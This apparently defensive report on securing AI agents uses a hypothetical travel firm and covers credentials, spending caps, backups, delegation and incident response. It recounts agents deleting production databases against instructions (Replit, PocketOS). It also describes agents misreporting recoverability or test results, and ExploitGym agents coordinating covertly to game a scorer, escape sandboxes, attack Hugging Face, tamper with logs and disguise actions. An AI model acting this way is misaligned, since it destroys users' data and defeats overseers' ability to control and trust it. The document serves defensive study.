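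*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) provides a small piece of evidence from a trading application with eight planted security holes. A check based on a list of forbidden text caught two of them. A check that compared a declared list of permissions with everything the program's code could reach caught all eight. But the same person built the system, planted the holes and ran the test. The second check also traced paths through the code, so the permissions list alone doesn't explain its better result.

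Takashita also found a weakness in both kinds of list. After every named tool for a given effect was removed, a coding agent could still produce 5 of 10 effects through its command line. A permitted list therefore protects very little if it includes a command line or a whole browser. Stein found that use of these general-purpose tools was growing fastest. Clinton likewise warns that if the "delete" action is removed from a connector, an agent with an engineer's browser could still delete the same thing there.

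McKerchar recommends fixed tools for the most sensitive services. The agent picks a tool and fills in a few values, and a separate program writes the request and adds the credential, so the agent can't change the destination or make a new kind of request. A gym tool called "leave waiting list" could take the member's identity from the account and accept no other name. Andrew's agent could then have removed only Andrew from the list, despite the flaw in the booking system.

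The drawback is that someone must define every tool in advance, and the agent can't improvise when a task is unusual. McKerchar suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive services. Before enforcing its permission rules, a firm can also run them in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, to see how much legitimate work they would interrupt.

### Narrower tokens and checked results

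A list of permitted actions limits what an agent can do, and the agent's token can limit which records those actions affect. OpenAI recommends starting each task with a token that identifies the agent, the person it works for and the task's purpose. The agent's software then exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular service and action.

For a refund request, the travel firm could issue a credential that gives access to one booking and expires after ten minutes. If the agent went wrong, it could expose or damage only that booking. Some outside services offer only broad permissions. For those, the firm has to use a program that holds the broad token and passes on only requests about the right booking.

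OpenAI advises firms to prepare both to stop an agent and to cancel its tokens. The tokens stay valid after the agent is stopped, and cancelling them doesn't stop work already under way. Cowork has a single switch that disables connectors for every user, including in active sessions. Administrators can also turn off writing for one connector while leaving the rest running.

Software should also inspect what the tools return. Anthropic's products can use a small, fast model to check results for hostile instructions before the main model reads the results. This check adds a delay and misses some attacks, but Anthropic still prefers it to reviewing logs later, because once hostile instructions have misled the agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

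Ordinary software can do part of this job more reliably. When the refund assistant looks up a transaction with the payment company, it needs the amount, date and status. If the payment record also has a free-text note that the customer can fill in, the connector can remove the note so any instructions in it never reach the model.

### Caps on money and on actions

Some failures will get past all of these measures, so the travel firm should decide in advance how much it is willing to lose. OpenAI recommends enforcing payment limits as close as possible to the payment itself. The firm's payment company, or a program that checks payments before they reach it, should refuse any payment over the limit, whatever the agent requests.

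If the firm caps each refund at 100 euros and allows 50 a day, it can lose at most 5,000 euros a day. With only the cap on size, an agent that wrongly refunded all of the day's 600 bookings could pay out 60,000 euros, and with only the limit on number, 50 refunds for expensive holidays could cost far more than 5,000.

The count must cover all the agent's sessions together, since two sessions with separate limits could pay out 10,000 euros. If the agent goes wrong on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, three days of refunds will come to 15,000 euros. An alert at 20 refunds would help. So would a rule that refunds can go only to the card used for the purchase, so that an attacker can't collect the money.

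The caps will sometimes delay legitimate refunds. If a hotel closes and 80 customers are each owed 60 euros, 30 of them must wait for a clerk or for the next day. For these exceptions, and for refunds above 100 euros, McKerchar describes an approval process where a person confirms the request on their own device. The system then issues a token that is valid only for that transaction, so the agent can't reuse the approval.

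A limit in euros doesn't prevent losses like the place on the gym's waiting list. If the travel firm's agent wrongly cancels a seat on a full flight, the airline may sell it to someone else within minutes, and a refund won't get it back. The firm should therefore set the agent's limit on cancellations to zero and have a clerk approve each one.

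## From mid-2025: agents with access to live business systems

Developers generally try out changes on a copy of the system, usually called a development, test or staging environment. Once a change works, they move it to production, the system their customers use. An outage in the test copy may delay a programmer by a few hours. If production goes down, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation explains, customers lose access and the firm loses money.

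A good test copy looks much like production to a program. It has the same software and table names, because a test on a different system would show little about how production behaves. A command that deletes invented customers from the copy will also delete real ones from production if it is sent there by mistake with a login that works.

A production-connected agent (category 7) can change the live system. Some agents need this access, such as one that issues refunds in a booking system. Others get it by accident while working on a test copy, because the test and live systems share a database or because the agent can read a file containing a production credential.

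### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from a user's description. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was using it to develop a product in July 2025. He had called a code freeze, a period when nobody changes the program. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, a Japanese article on agent failures, he told the agent 11 times to change nothing. But the agent judged that recreating some database tables was the cleanest fix, and destroyed more than 1,200 live records.

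The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work". According to Fortune (2025), the recovery was manual, and Lemkin suspected the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. A user who trusted that answer might have abandoned recoverable data. After a failure, a firm should ask whoever runs the backups, rather than the agent, what can be recovered.

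Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. It also worked on better rollback and a planning-only mode, according to Fortune, and on staging environments, according to The Stack. The separation matters most, because until then Lemkin's 11 instructions to the agent had been the main protection for the live records.

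### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post written the next day by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account.

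1. **The fault.** The agent ran into a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
2. **The token.** The agent looked for a Railway access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it was valid for every operation, including deleting volumes.
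3. **The call.** The agent sent one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The API didn't ask for confirmation, and the volume held the production database.
4. **The backups.** The same request removed the volume's backups. Railway's documentation had warned that wiping a volume deletes them.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could still find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

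The restored database came from an old backup and lacked PocketOS's newest customers, but Stripe, the payment company, was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

### Whether the data came back

Published accounts differ on how the case ended. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from recent months. A month after the deletion, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data security company Cyera, still described some of that data as permanently lost. Both versions match what Crane knew on the Saturday.

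Railway later recovered the database, and the customer has "all their data", according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's own blog. Euronews (2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on the Monday. The rental firms still had serious problems over the weekend.

Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every customer's data in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The agent's request had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used, but PocketOS couldn't find or restore it by itself. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the data was back within an hour of Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepping in. Crane had waited more than 30 hours by then,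 which suggests that most of the outage was spent finding out whether recovery was possible.

Other customers couldn't count on the same result. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume and asked for help on Railway's support forum, in the thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Customers could undo only deletions made in the dashboard, and only within 48 hours.

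Railway closed that gap within a week of the PocketOS case. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours, so that "an overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip". It now delays the deletion of backups as well.

### The dispute over blame

Much of the coverage focused on what reporters called the agent's confession. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Darren Guccione, who runs the password security company Keeper Security, called this explanation "revealing" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent*.

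A legal commentary on Mondaq blames the PocketOS incident not on the AI but on an access token with too many permissions, the lack of a confirmation step, backups stored beside the data, and the lack of human approval for irreversible commands.

The two sides agree more than this suggests. Guccione diagnosed a failure of access control "enabled by unconstrained autonomy", and Crane thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's because they affected every Railway customer. But each side also makes claims that the facts don't support.

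The agent acted without authority. Crane and Railway agree that nobody told it to delete a database. By Crane's account, Cursor and PocketOS had both instructed it, though only in prompts, to avoid destructive commands unless asked.

The confession is weak evidence of anything further. A model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation, which may not match what caused it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* discusses the confession under the heading "Confessing without understanding". According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's agent was just as fluent when it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated its data catastrophe at 95 out of 100, but it was wrong about the rollback.

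Crane claimed that every Railway token had full permissions, and Mondaq repeats this. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

Crane still has a point in asking for tokens that can be limited by operation, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists only restrict where a token works. A token limited to PocketOS's production environment, where its customers' domains presumably were, might still have been able to delete the production volume. PocketOS also left the token in a file. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, one customer thought others would be fine if they didn't do the same.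 Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do.

Mondaq is right about the missing confirmation but wrong to call the deletion command "unauthenticated". Railway's API checked the token and accepted it. The fault was that a valid token allowed too much. If the command had needed no authentication, any stranger could have deleted any customer's database, and Railway would have had to fix its login system.

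Crane was right that one request could remove every backup he could see. He also suspected that Railway might be unable to recover data at the infrastructure level, but it could.

Several things had to go wrong together. The database would have survived if the agent had stopped to ask or if the token had been unable to delete volumes. If Railway had delayed the deletion, Crane could have cancelled it. Crane accepted part of this in the remark about the token, as did Railway in its post, where Tom's Hardware saw an apparent admission of "some culpability". Mondaq's conclusion is more useful for a firm deciding what to change, because the firm can test a token's permissions but can't guarantee how a model will behave.

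### Cyera's count of 188 cases

Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses, but most firms don't. Halamish and Tokarev tried to find out how often agents do this kind of damage. They collected 7,246 public reports dated September 2023 to May 2026 from the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of AI failures), OECD trackers, research, the security press and online forums. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand.

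This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, and in 188 of them an agent caused harm without any outside attacker. The largest group consists of 137 cases of "real-world damage":

| Kind of damage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Disrupted services | 30 |
| Records or results that were silently wrong | 23 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

In one of the disruptions, the coding agent Kiro at Amazon's cloud business chose to delete and recreate part of a production environment, and a cost-analysis service was down for about 13 hours. @IT adds that the engineer had wanted to fix a minor bug and that Kiro had the permissions of a system operator. In the silent cases, an agent might invent records or report that a test had passed when it hadn't, so the firm may not know it needs to restore anything.

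The study's totals are less reliable than they look. Its three main groups contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. The summary defines the 188 as cases of direct harm without an attacker, but later text describes them as cases involving production environments. The study also gets the outcome of the PocketOS case wrong, even though Railway had corrected it weeks earlier, so the manual review missed at least one error.

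Cyera also has a commercial reason to count cases generously, because its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series promoting the launch of its product Agent Guardian. Many of the cases are public, though, so anyone can check them.

The study found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from that December. More people were using coding agents by then, and more were probably posting about them. Nobody knows how many agents worked in production without trouble, so the count can't give a failure rate. It is good evidence that Replit and PocketOS weren't isolated incidents, but it is little help in estimating how likely the travel firm is to have one.

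### Separate credentials for each environment

Companies increasingly want agents in production, although keeping them out would be safest. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that giving agents enough access to take down an internal service had become routine and had made its developers more productive. It argues that companies give up more by not using agents as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team. But it judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high for release in April 2026.

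An agent that doesn't need access to the production system shouldn't have it. The travel firm can give the test copy its own login, then use that login to try a harmless change in the live booking system. If the change goes through, the two environments aren't separate. The test copy should contain invented customers, because an agent could leak 40,000 real records from a test copy without touching the live system.

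The firm also has to search the programmers' laptops for saved production credentials, including any meant for minor jobs such as managing domains. Railway now offers a way to connect agents without saving a token on the computer. The user logs in through a browser and picks the projects the agent may reach, and Railway then issues short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent connected this way can't "go rogue", because it gets only predefined tools, is too strong. The agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use, and if it also has a command line it can still pick up an old token from another file.

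Separate environments don't help with the refund agent, which has to work in the live system. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that such an agent needs its own account, with minimal permissions and a live record of what it does. At the travel firm, that account could add a refund to a booking but not delete the booking, and it would have no rights over the storage underneath the database.

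### Delayed deletion

A delay lets anyone who notices in time undo a deletion that would otherwise be permanent. If an agent at the travel firm deletes the booking database at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back in the office. A 96-hour delay would last until Tuesday evening. Railway emails a link for cancelling the deletion, and the firm should make sure these emails go to someone on duty. The agent's login must not be able to shorten the delay.

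Delayed deletion can confuse people. In August 2026 a Railway customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't working because the volumes still appeared in the list, and kept repeating the commands. The volumes were still within the 48-hour delay before deletion. An agent might make the same mistake and look for a more forceful method, so the system should report clearly that it has scheduled the deletion.

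If an agent overwrites data, for example by setting every booking to the same departure date, a delay doesn't help and the firm needs a backup.

### Backups the agent can't reach

The travel firm's nightly backup limits the loss to about 600 bookings only if the backup survives. If the login that runs the live database can also delete the backups, one bad command could destroy all 40,000 customer records. The backups should be in a separate account whose login isn't stored anywhere the agent can read. The live system should be able to add new copies there but not delete old ones.

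Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to protecting a common kind of database, describes point-in-time recovery, which can reduce the firm's loss even further. The database continuously sends a record of its changes to other storage, and the firm can use that record to build a new copy of the database as it stood just before the bad command. If the record is never more than five minutes behind, the firm loses about two bookings instead of 600. The storage must also be out of the agent's reach, or the same token could delete both the database and the record.

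The guide warns that "a backup you have never restored is unverified". Antipov (2026) reported on 30 July 2026, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

A Swedish reality show also lost its finished season in the autumn of 2026 because a backup failed. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* relays a newspaper's claim that an agent with access to the production company's server deleted the edit. The broadcaster blamed human factors and the backup system but did not rule out AI. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027. A working backup would have prevented most of that delay, whether or not an agent deleted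 the files.

A restore drill at the travel firm should measure how long recovery takes as well as whether the data comes back. The firm takes about 25 bookings an hour, so a 30-hour outage like PocketOS's would delay about 750 bookings even if the firm recovered every record. The drill should also include the firm's partners. If the firm restores the previous night's backup, airlines will still hold seats for that day's customers and the payment company will still have their money, but the firm won't know who those customers are until someone compares its records with the partners' records.

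### Staged changes, and approval for what can't be undone

Staging a change means preparing it without applying it. Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project and shows what will differ, and nothing takes effect until a person deploys them. Railway's own agent has to stage every destructive operation. The travel firm could do the same. When an agent prepares to cancel the 58 bookings on a grounded flight, the software first counts the bookings the command would affect. If the count is 580, a clerk can see that something is wrong without reading the command.

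Crane wants acts that nobody can undo to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet that requirement, because an agent can type a name. A text message to a manager's phone is better. An email also works, unless the agent can read that mailbox. The firm should ask for confirmation rarely, because people readily approve requests they see all day.

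Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of its 344 cases, according to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report. That would be true only if the people asked had refused. The same report quotes Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of the company Git in Sky, who suggests a stricter division of work: the agent gathers data and drafts a plan, a person approves it, and a separate program carries it out. This keeps the credentials that could do the damage away from the agent.

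Suppose the travel firm wants to remove 3,000 customers who haven't booked for ten years. The agent can read the records and draft the list. A manager checks a sample and approves that exact list, and a small program deletes those records after the 96-hour delay. The program also rejects any list of more than 5,000 names, so it would delete nothing if the agent listed all 40,000 customers and the manager approved without looking.

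## 2026: agents that work across a whole organisation

Suppose the travel firm hires a clerk who starts on Monday, and a manager tells an agent to get everything ready. That agent has a second agent create a mailbox, a third add the clerk to the payroll and a fourth order a building pass. Each works in a different department's system and records the result in notes that all four can read.

An organisation-wide agent (category 8) works across many departments' systems and accounts, usually alongside other agents. Because the agents share memory, exchange messages and hand each other parts of a job, a failure in one can reach systems that only the others can open, even though each permission it holds may be ordinary. One organisation controls all the agents, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call singular governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

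An organisation can run more agents than people can watch step by step. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands for one set of security tests, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. It expects this kind of supervision to work much less well when people run several agents at once.

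### What a helper inherits

An agent delegates when it hands work to another agent, called a sub-agent. The easiest way to build this is to give the sub-agent the first agent's login. A sub-agent that only needs to order a building pass can then also open the payroll.

Existing login standards solve part of this problem. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) explains that one of these standards can record that an agent is acting for another agent, which is acting for a person. But the standard doesn't reduce permissions at each step, so the firm has to do that itself.

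Permissions can also spread without any delegation. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at installation. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can change contracts and approve payments through it. No alert goes off, because the records show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

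This is Hardy's confused deputy with much broader permissions. The tool looked low-risk because the owner judged it in isolation. A currency converter has no access to anything, but if the travel firm's payment agent acts on its output, a false exchange rate can change every payment. The firm should therefore review a tool according to the permissions of the agents that use it.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking permissions at every request and separating the agents that plan, read and act. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. Each delegation should have a record of who granted what and an expiry time, so that the building-pass agent loses its access once it has ordered the pass.

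### How one agent's error becomes another's input

Suppose an airline cancels one of its ten flights on a Friday, and a travel firm's flight agent misreads the notice and records all ten as cancelled. The firm has 58 customers on each flight. The refund agent reads the record and issues 50 refunds before reaching its daily cap. The hotel agent has no cap, so it releases the rooms of all 580 customers, 522 of whom are still travelling.

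The refund and hotel agents did their jobs correctly and stayed within their permissions, so a check on either would have found nothing wrong. The firm could have prevented most of the damage by having ordinary software confirm each cancellation with the airline before any agent acted on the note.

Shared memory can spread an attack in the same way. A malicious instruction in one agent's notes reaches every other agent that reads them, including agents that never open outside mail.

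When agents share a memory, testing each one separately can miss dangerous combinations of tools. Suppose the firm's mail agent reads strangers' emails but can't open private data, while its payroll agent opens private data but reads nothing from outside. Each may pass Willison's test and Meta's Rule of Two. But a stranger's text can pass from the mail agent to the payroll agent through their shared memory. The firm has to apply the tests to all the agents that share a memory, as if they were one agent.

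People can also put hostile text where agents will find it, as Anthropic staff did when they shared the harmful prompt from their phishing exercise on Slack. They added a string to the thread that could reveal whether an agent had read the prompt, but it couldn't stop the agent from following it. Anthropic concluded that the tools people use to investigate an attack can also be attacked. Such a prompt is safer in a folder that no agent's login can open.

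Using several agents can also improve security. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can read an untrusted page and return only structured facts, such as a date and a price, so the main agent never sees the page. But the main agent may trust the sub-agent's report more than it would trust the page, because the report came from inside the system. It is then more likely to follow any instruction from the page that survives in the report.

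The travel firm can reduce this danger by having software accept only fixed fields from the sub-agent. Shared notes should also record where each entry originally came from. If the mail agent copies a sentence from a customer's email and three other agents then copy it in turn, the record should still name the customer's email as the source.

### Working out which agent did it

Suppose one agent plans a payment, another looks up the supplier's details and a third sends the money to the wrong account. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that in such a chain it can be hard to tell which agent or design decision caused the error, because each agent's log covers only part of the process. If all three share a login, the bank's records won't even show which one sent the payment.

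The Directorate recommends giving every agent its own identity and secret keys. The organisation keeps a register of approved agents and refuses access to any agent that isn't on it. Separate keys also make an incident easier to contain, because staff can cancel one agent's keys without stopping the others.

Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have an identity of its own or act as an extension of its user, and suspects the answer is a mixture of the two. A mixture makes sense for the travel firm's records. An entry could record that the payroll agent added an employee at the request of the onboarding agent, which was working for a named manager. The firm would then know which software to examine and which person to ask.

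These records are useful only if the agents can't alter them. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping agents in separate environments without write access to the logs. In the largest incident so far involving agents that worked together, some of the agents tampered with their own records.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox to keep the agents apart, but they could all download software packages from the same internal store, Artifactory.

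Some tasks were impossible because the weakness the agent was supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. METR found that agents given these tasks often looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so noticed traces of other agents in the store. On 8 July one of them began using the store as a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

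The agents also set up a hierarchy that nobody at OpenAI had designed. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which passed on parts of their work. In nine of 30 randomly sampled runs, METR found that an agent had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

The agents were trying to fool the software that scored the test. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would read their records and reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The attack on Hugging Face began with the search for information about the scorer, and agents joined it even after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

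Agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the store. They then broke into Hugging Face using login credentials that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in the company's systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure, and took four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and told Hugging Face the next day.

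It could have noticed sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI gives the dates:

- **12 and 13 May:** Agents in training runs leave each other notes in the store, using a credential that OpenAI had given to all of them.
- **26 June:** Agents exploit a flaw to gain administrator rights over the store.
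- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and the improvised message board, but advise that the test doesn't need to stop.
- **4 to 6 July:** The agents' activity crashes the store late on 4 July. OpenAI takes it offline the next day, and over 5 and 6 July it removes the shared credential from new work and blocks the known flaws.
- **7 July:** The tests resume.

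The new message board appeared a day later. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents still shared a package store. According to METR, the minimal permissions needed to install a package were enough to leave a message there. Lampson described this kind of problem in 1973. Programs that can't communicate directly may still signal to each other through a service they both use. Giving each agent a separate read-only copy of the packages would have closed this channel.

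Training may also have contributed. OpenAI says the agents that built the July board ran on an internal research model that had been trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. This doesn't show that the model learned the behaviour then, but developers should check what agents could reach during training as well as afterwards.

METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. A firm that relies on an agent's own account of its work could miss disguised actions. A record made by the proxy or service that received the agent's request would be harder for the agent to falsify.

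OpenAI's plans include stricter network and access controls, more confined execution, monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central incident team. Central coordination matters because the staff who investigated the June alert knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the board's significance wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

### What the attack can't show about companies

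The figure of 700 out of 1,200 can't be used as a rate for office agents. OpenAI had told these agents to attack software, and had switched off the safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that its products use. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents also faced a common obstacle, which gave them a reason to work together. The travel firm's payroll and hotel agents would rarely face the same obstacle. The 1,200 were also a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started.

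OpenAI argues that its products' guardrails would have detected that the activity was unsafe. That may be right, but the company is judging its own safeguards.

The outside evidence is also limited. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally started on 26 June, though nearly all its transcripts date from 7 July or later. The account of the May warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

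Isolation can fail in the same way at ordinary companies. A firm may put every agent in its own sandbox but give them all the same package store, folder or ticket system. The firm can test the isolation by using one agent's login to write a harmless note in the shared location and another agent's login to try to read it.

### A limit that can't grow as work is handed on

Muruaga, an independent researcher, proposes a way to guarantee that when one agent delegates work to another, the second can't access anything the first can't. Every action passes through a checkpoint outside the model. The checkpoint keeps a list of what each agent may use and a running total of the risk each agent has taken.

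Each resource has a weight between 0 and 1. By default, 40 per cent of the weight depends on how many people or systems the resource affects, 40 per cent on how hard the effect is to undo, and 20 per cent on how sensitive the data is. Muruaga's examples are:

| Resource | Weight |
|---|---|
| One user's calendar entry | 0.14 |
| A shared team document | 0.40 |
| A customer's personal record | 0.72 |
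| Sending an email outside the organisation | 0.78 |
| A production database | 0.88 |

Each agent also has a ceiling on the total weight it may use. Its largest possible blast radius is the set of resources that are on its permitted list and fit within what remains:

largest blast radius = {permitted resources whose weight ≤ ceiling − amount already used}

Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 0.5 and has used 0.3. It can reach only permitted resources with a weight of 0.2 or less, which include the calendar entry but not the team document. After the agent changes the calendar entry, it has used 0.44, and the remaining 0.06 is too little to reach anything in the table.

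The set can include more than the agent could use in practice. For example, when the whole 0.5 is still available, the document and the calendar entry each fit, but together they weigh 0.54, so the agent can use only one of them.

Under Muruaga's theorem, a delegate's set always lies within its delegator's. The proof first shows that the permitted list can't grow, because the delegate's list contains only resources that are on the delegator's list and that the delegate's own role allows. It then shows that the remaining amount can't grow either, because the delegate's ceiling is no higher than the delegator's and everything the delegator has already used counts against it from the start. The same reasoning applies at each further delegation.

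The theorem allows a delegate's ceiling to equal its delegator's, but Muruaga's default sets it at 70 per cent of the delegator's. In the example, a delegate would have a ceiling of 0.35 and start with 0.3 used. The remaining 0.05 wouldn't cover even a calendar entry, so a firm using this default would have to set high ceilings at the top or its sub-agents could do nothing.

The guarantee holds only if software outside the model narrows the permissions, every delegate inherits the amount already used, and a resource has the same weight for every agent in the chain. It also assumes that an attacker can't take over the checkpoint or forge its signatures. In June, a flaw in OpenAI's package store gave an agent administrator rights that nobody had granted it. If the checkpoint had a similar flaw, the guarantee would no longer hold.

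The proof also covers only a single chain of delegation. If five sub-agents work in parallel and each has 0.2 left, they could use 1.0 in total unless the checkpoint tracks their combined use.

Another weakness is that the weights aren't proportional to damage. One customer's record weighs 0.72 and a whole production database only 0.88, though the database may hold 40,000 such records. The weights can help decide which resources to keep from an agent, but the travel firm would still need to count records to estimate the damage.

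### How well the checkpoint worked in tests

Muruaga tested 99 chains of two to eight steps, and the checkpoint followed its rules in all of them, allowing or refusing the actions as expected.

A harder test covered the checkpoint's other main rule, which prohibits certain combinations of actions in one session, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing someone outside the organisation. The test inserted an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had already taken control of the model. The checkpoint reduced the success rate for attempts to steal data from between 75 and 100 per cent, depending on the type of work, to zero. It reduced the rate for destructive actions from 38.6 to 4 per cent.

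The checkpoint also blocked legitimate work. In tests, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved some actions.

All the benchmarks were artificial, with no data from a working company. The results also depended on a complete list of prohibited combinations. In another benchmark, when Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate for data theft rose from zero to 39.9 per cent.

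The most serious gap for organisation-wide agents is that the checkpoint's memory of past actions covers only one session. An agent can read a confidential file in one session and send its contents out in the next. Shared notes make this easy, because they outlast the session and any agent can read them. A firm would need to track the data itself, for example by labelling notes that contain customer details and blocking anything with that label from being sent outside.

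### Dividing 40,000 records among five agents

The travel firm wants to find customers whose passports will expire before their holidays. A coordinating agent starts five sub-agents to share the work. If they inherit its login, each can reach all 40,000 customer records. If the firm instead gives each sub-agent a login for a different fifth of the customers, each can reach 8,000.

Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance a month of a failure that exposes everything it can reach, and that failures are independent:

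| Arrangement | Records one failure can expose | Expected number exposed each month |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does all the work | 40,000 | 400 |
| Five sub-agents inherit everything | 40,000 | about 1,960 |
| Five sub-agents divide the records | 8,000 | 400 |

If the five sub-agents inherit their permissions, the firm has five chances of a full leak instead of one. Dividing the records among them brings the expected loss back to that of a single agent and makes the worst single failure much smaller. But if the sub-agents share notes, one malicious instruction could reach all five and expose all 40,000 records. This task doesn't require shared notes, because each sub-agent can return its own list of booking numbers.

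The table leaves out the coordinating agent. In Muruaga's model, an agent can pass on only the access it already has, so the coordinator must be able to reach all 40,000 records itself. If the firm instead has an ordinary program issue the five logins and cancel them when the work is finished, no model has access to every record.

### Stopping a fault that has already spread

By the time staff notice that one agent has gone wrong, other agents may already have acted on its output. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) compared ways of responding. They ran workflows with seven agents at three sites, introduced a fault and raised an alert. They then counted the runs in which no further harmful action reached a protected system, and measured how much of the unaffected work survived.

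| Response to the alert | Runs with no further harm, out of 54 | Unaffected work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the faulty agent's later messages | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Block all protected outputs | 54 | 65% |
| Stop everything that comes later in the workflow | 54 | 38% |
| AIRLOCK: pause every affected agent | 54 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK: block only the dangerous actions | 54 | 100% |

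Stopping one agent or its team usually came too late, because agents elsewhere had already read the bad data. Blocking everything worked but also stopped healthy agents.

AIRLOCK records which agent read which output. After an alert, it traces that record forward from the faulty output and finds every agent the fault has reached. It can then pause all of them or look for the smallest set of blocks that separates the bad data from the systems it could harm. The second method also considers how long each block takes to arrive, because a late block can't stop the action. It holds extra actions until the sites confirm that the blocks are in place, then releases those it doesn't need to hold.

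At the travel firm, pausing every affected agent after the false cancellation notice would stop both the refund agent and the hotel agent. The finer method could remove the hotel agent's permission to release rooms but still let it answer clerks' questions about other bookings.

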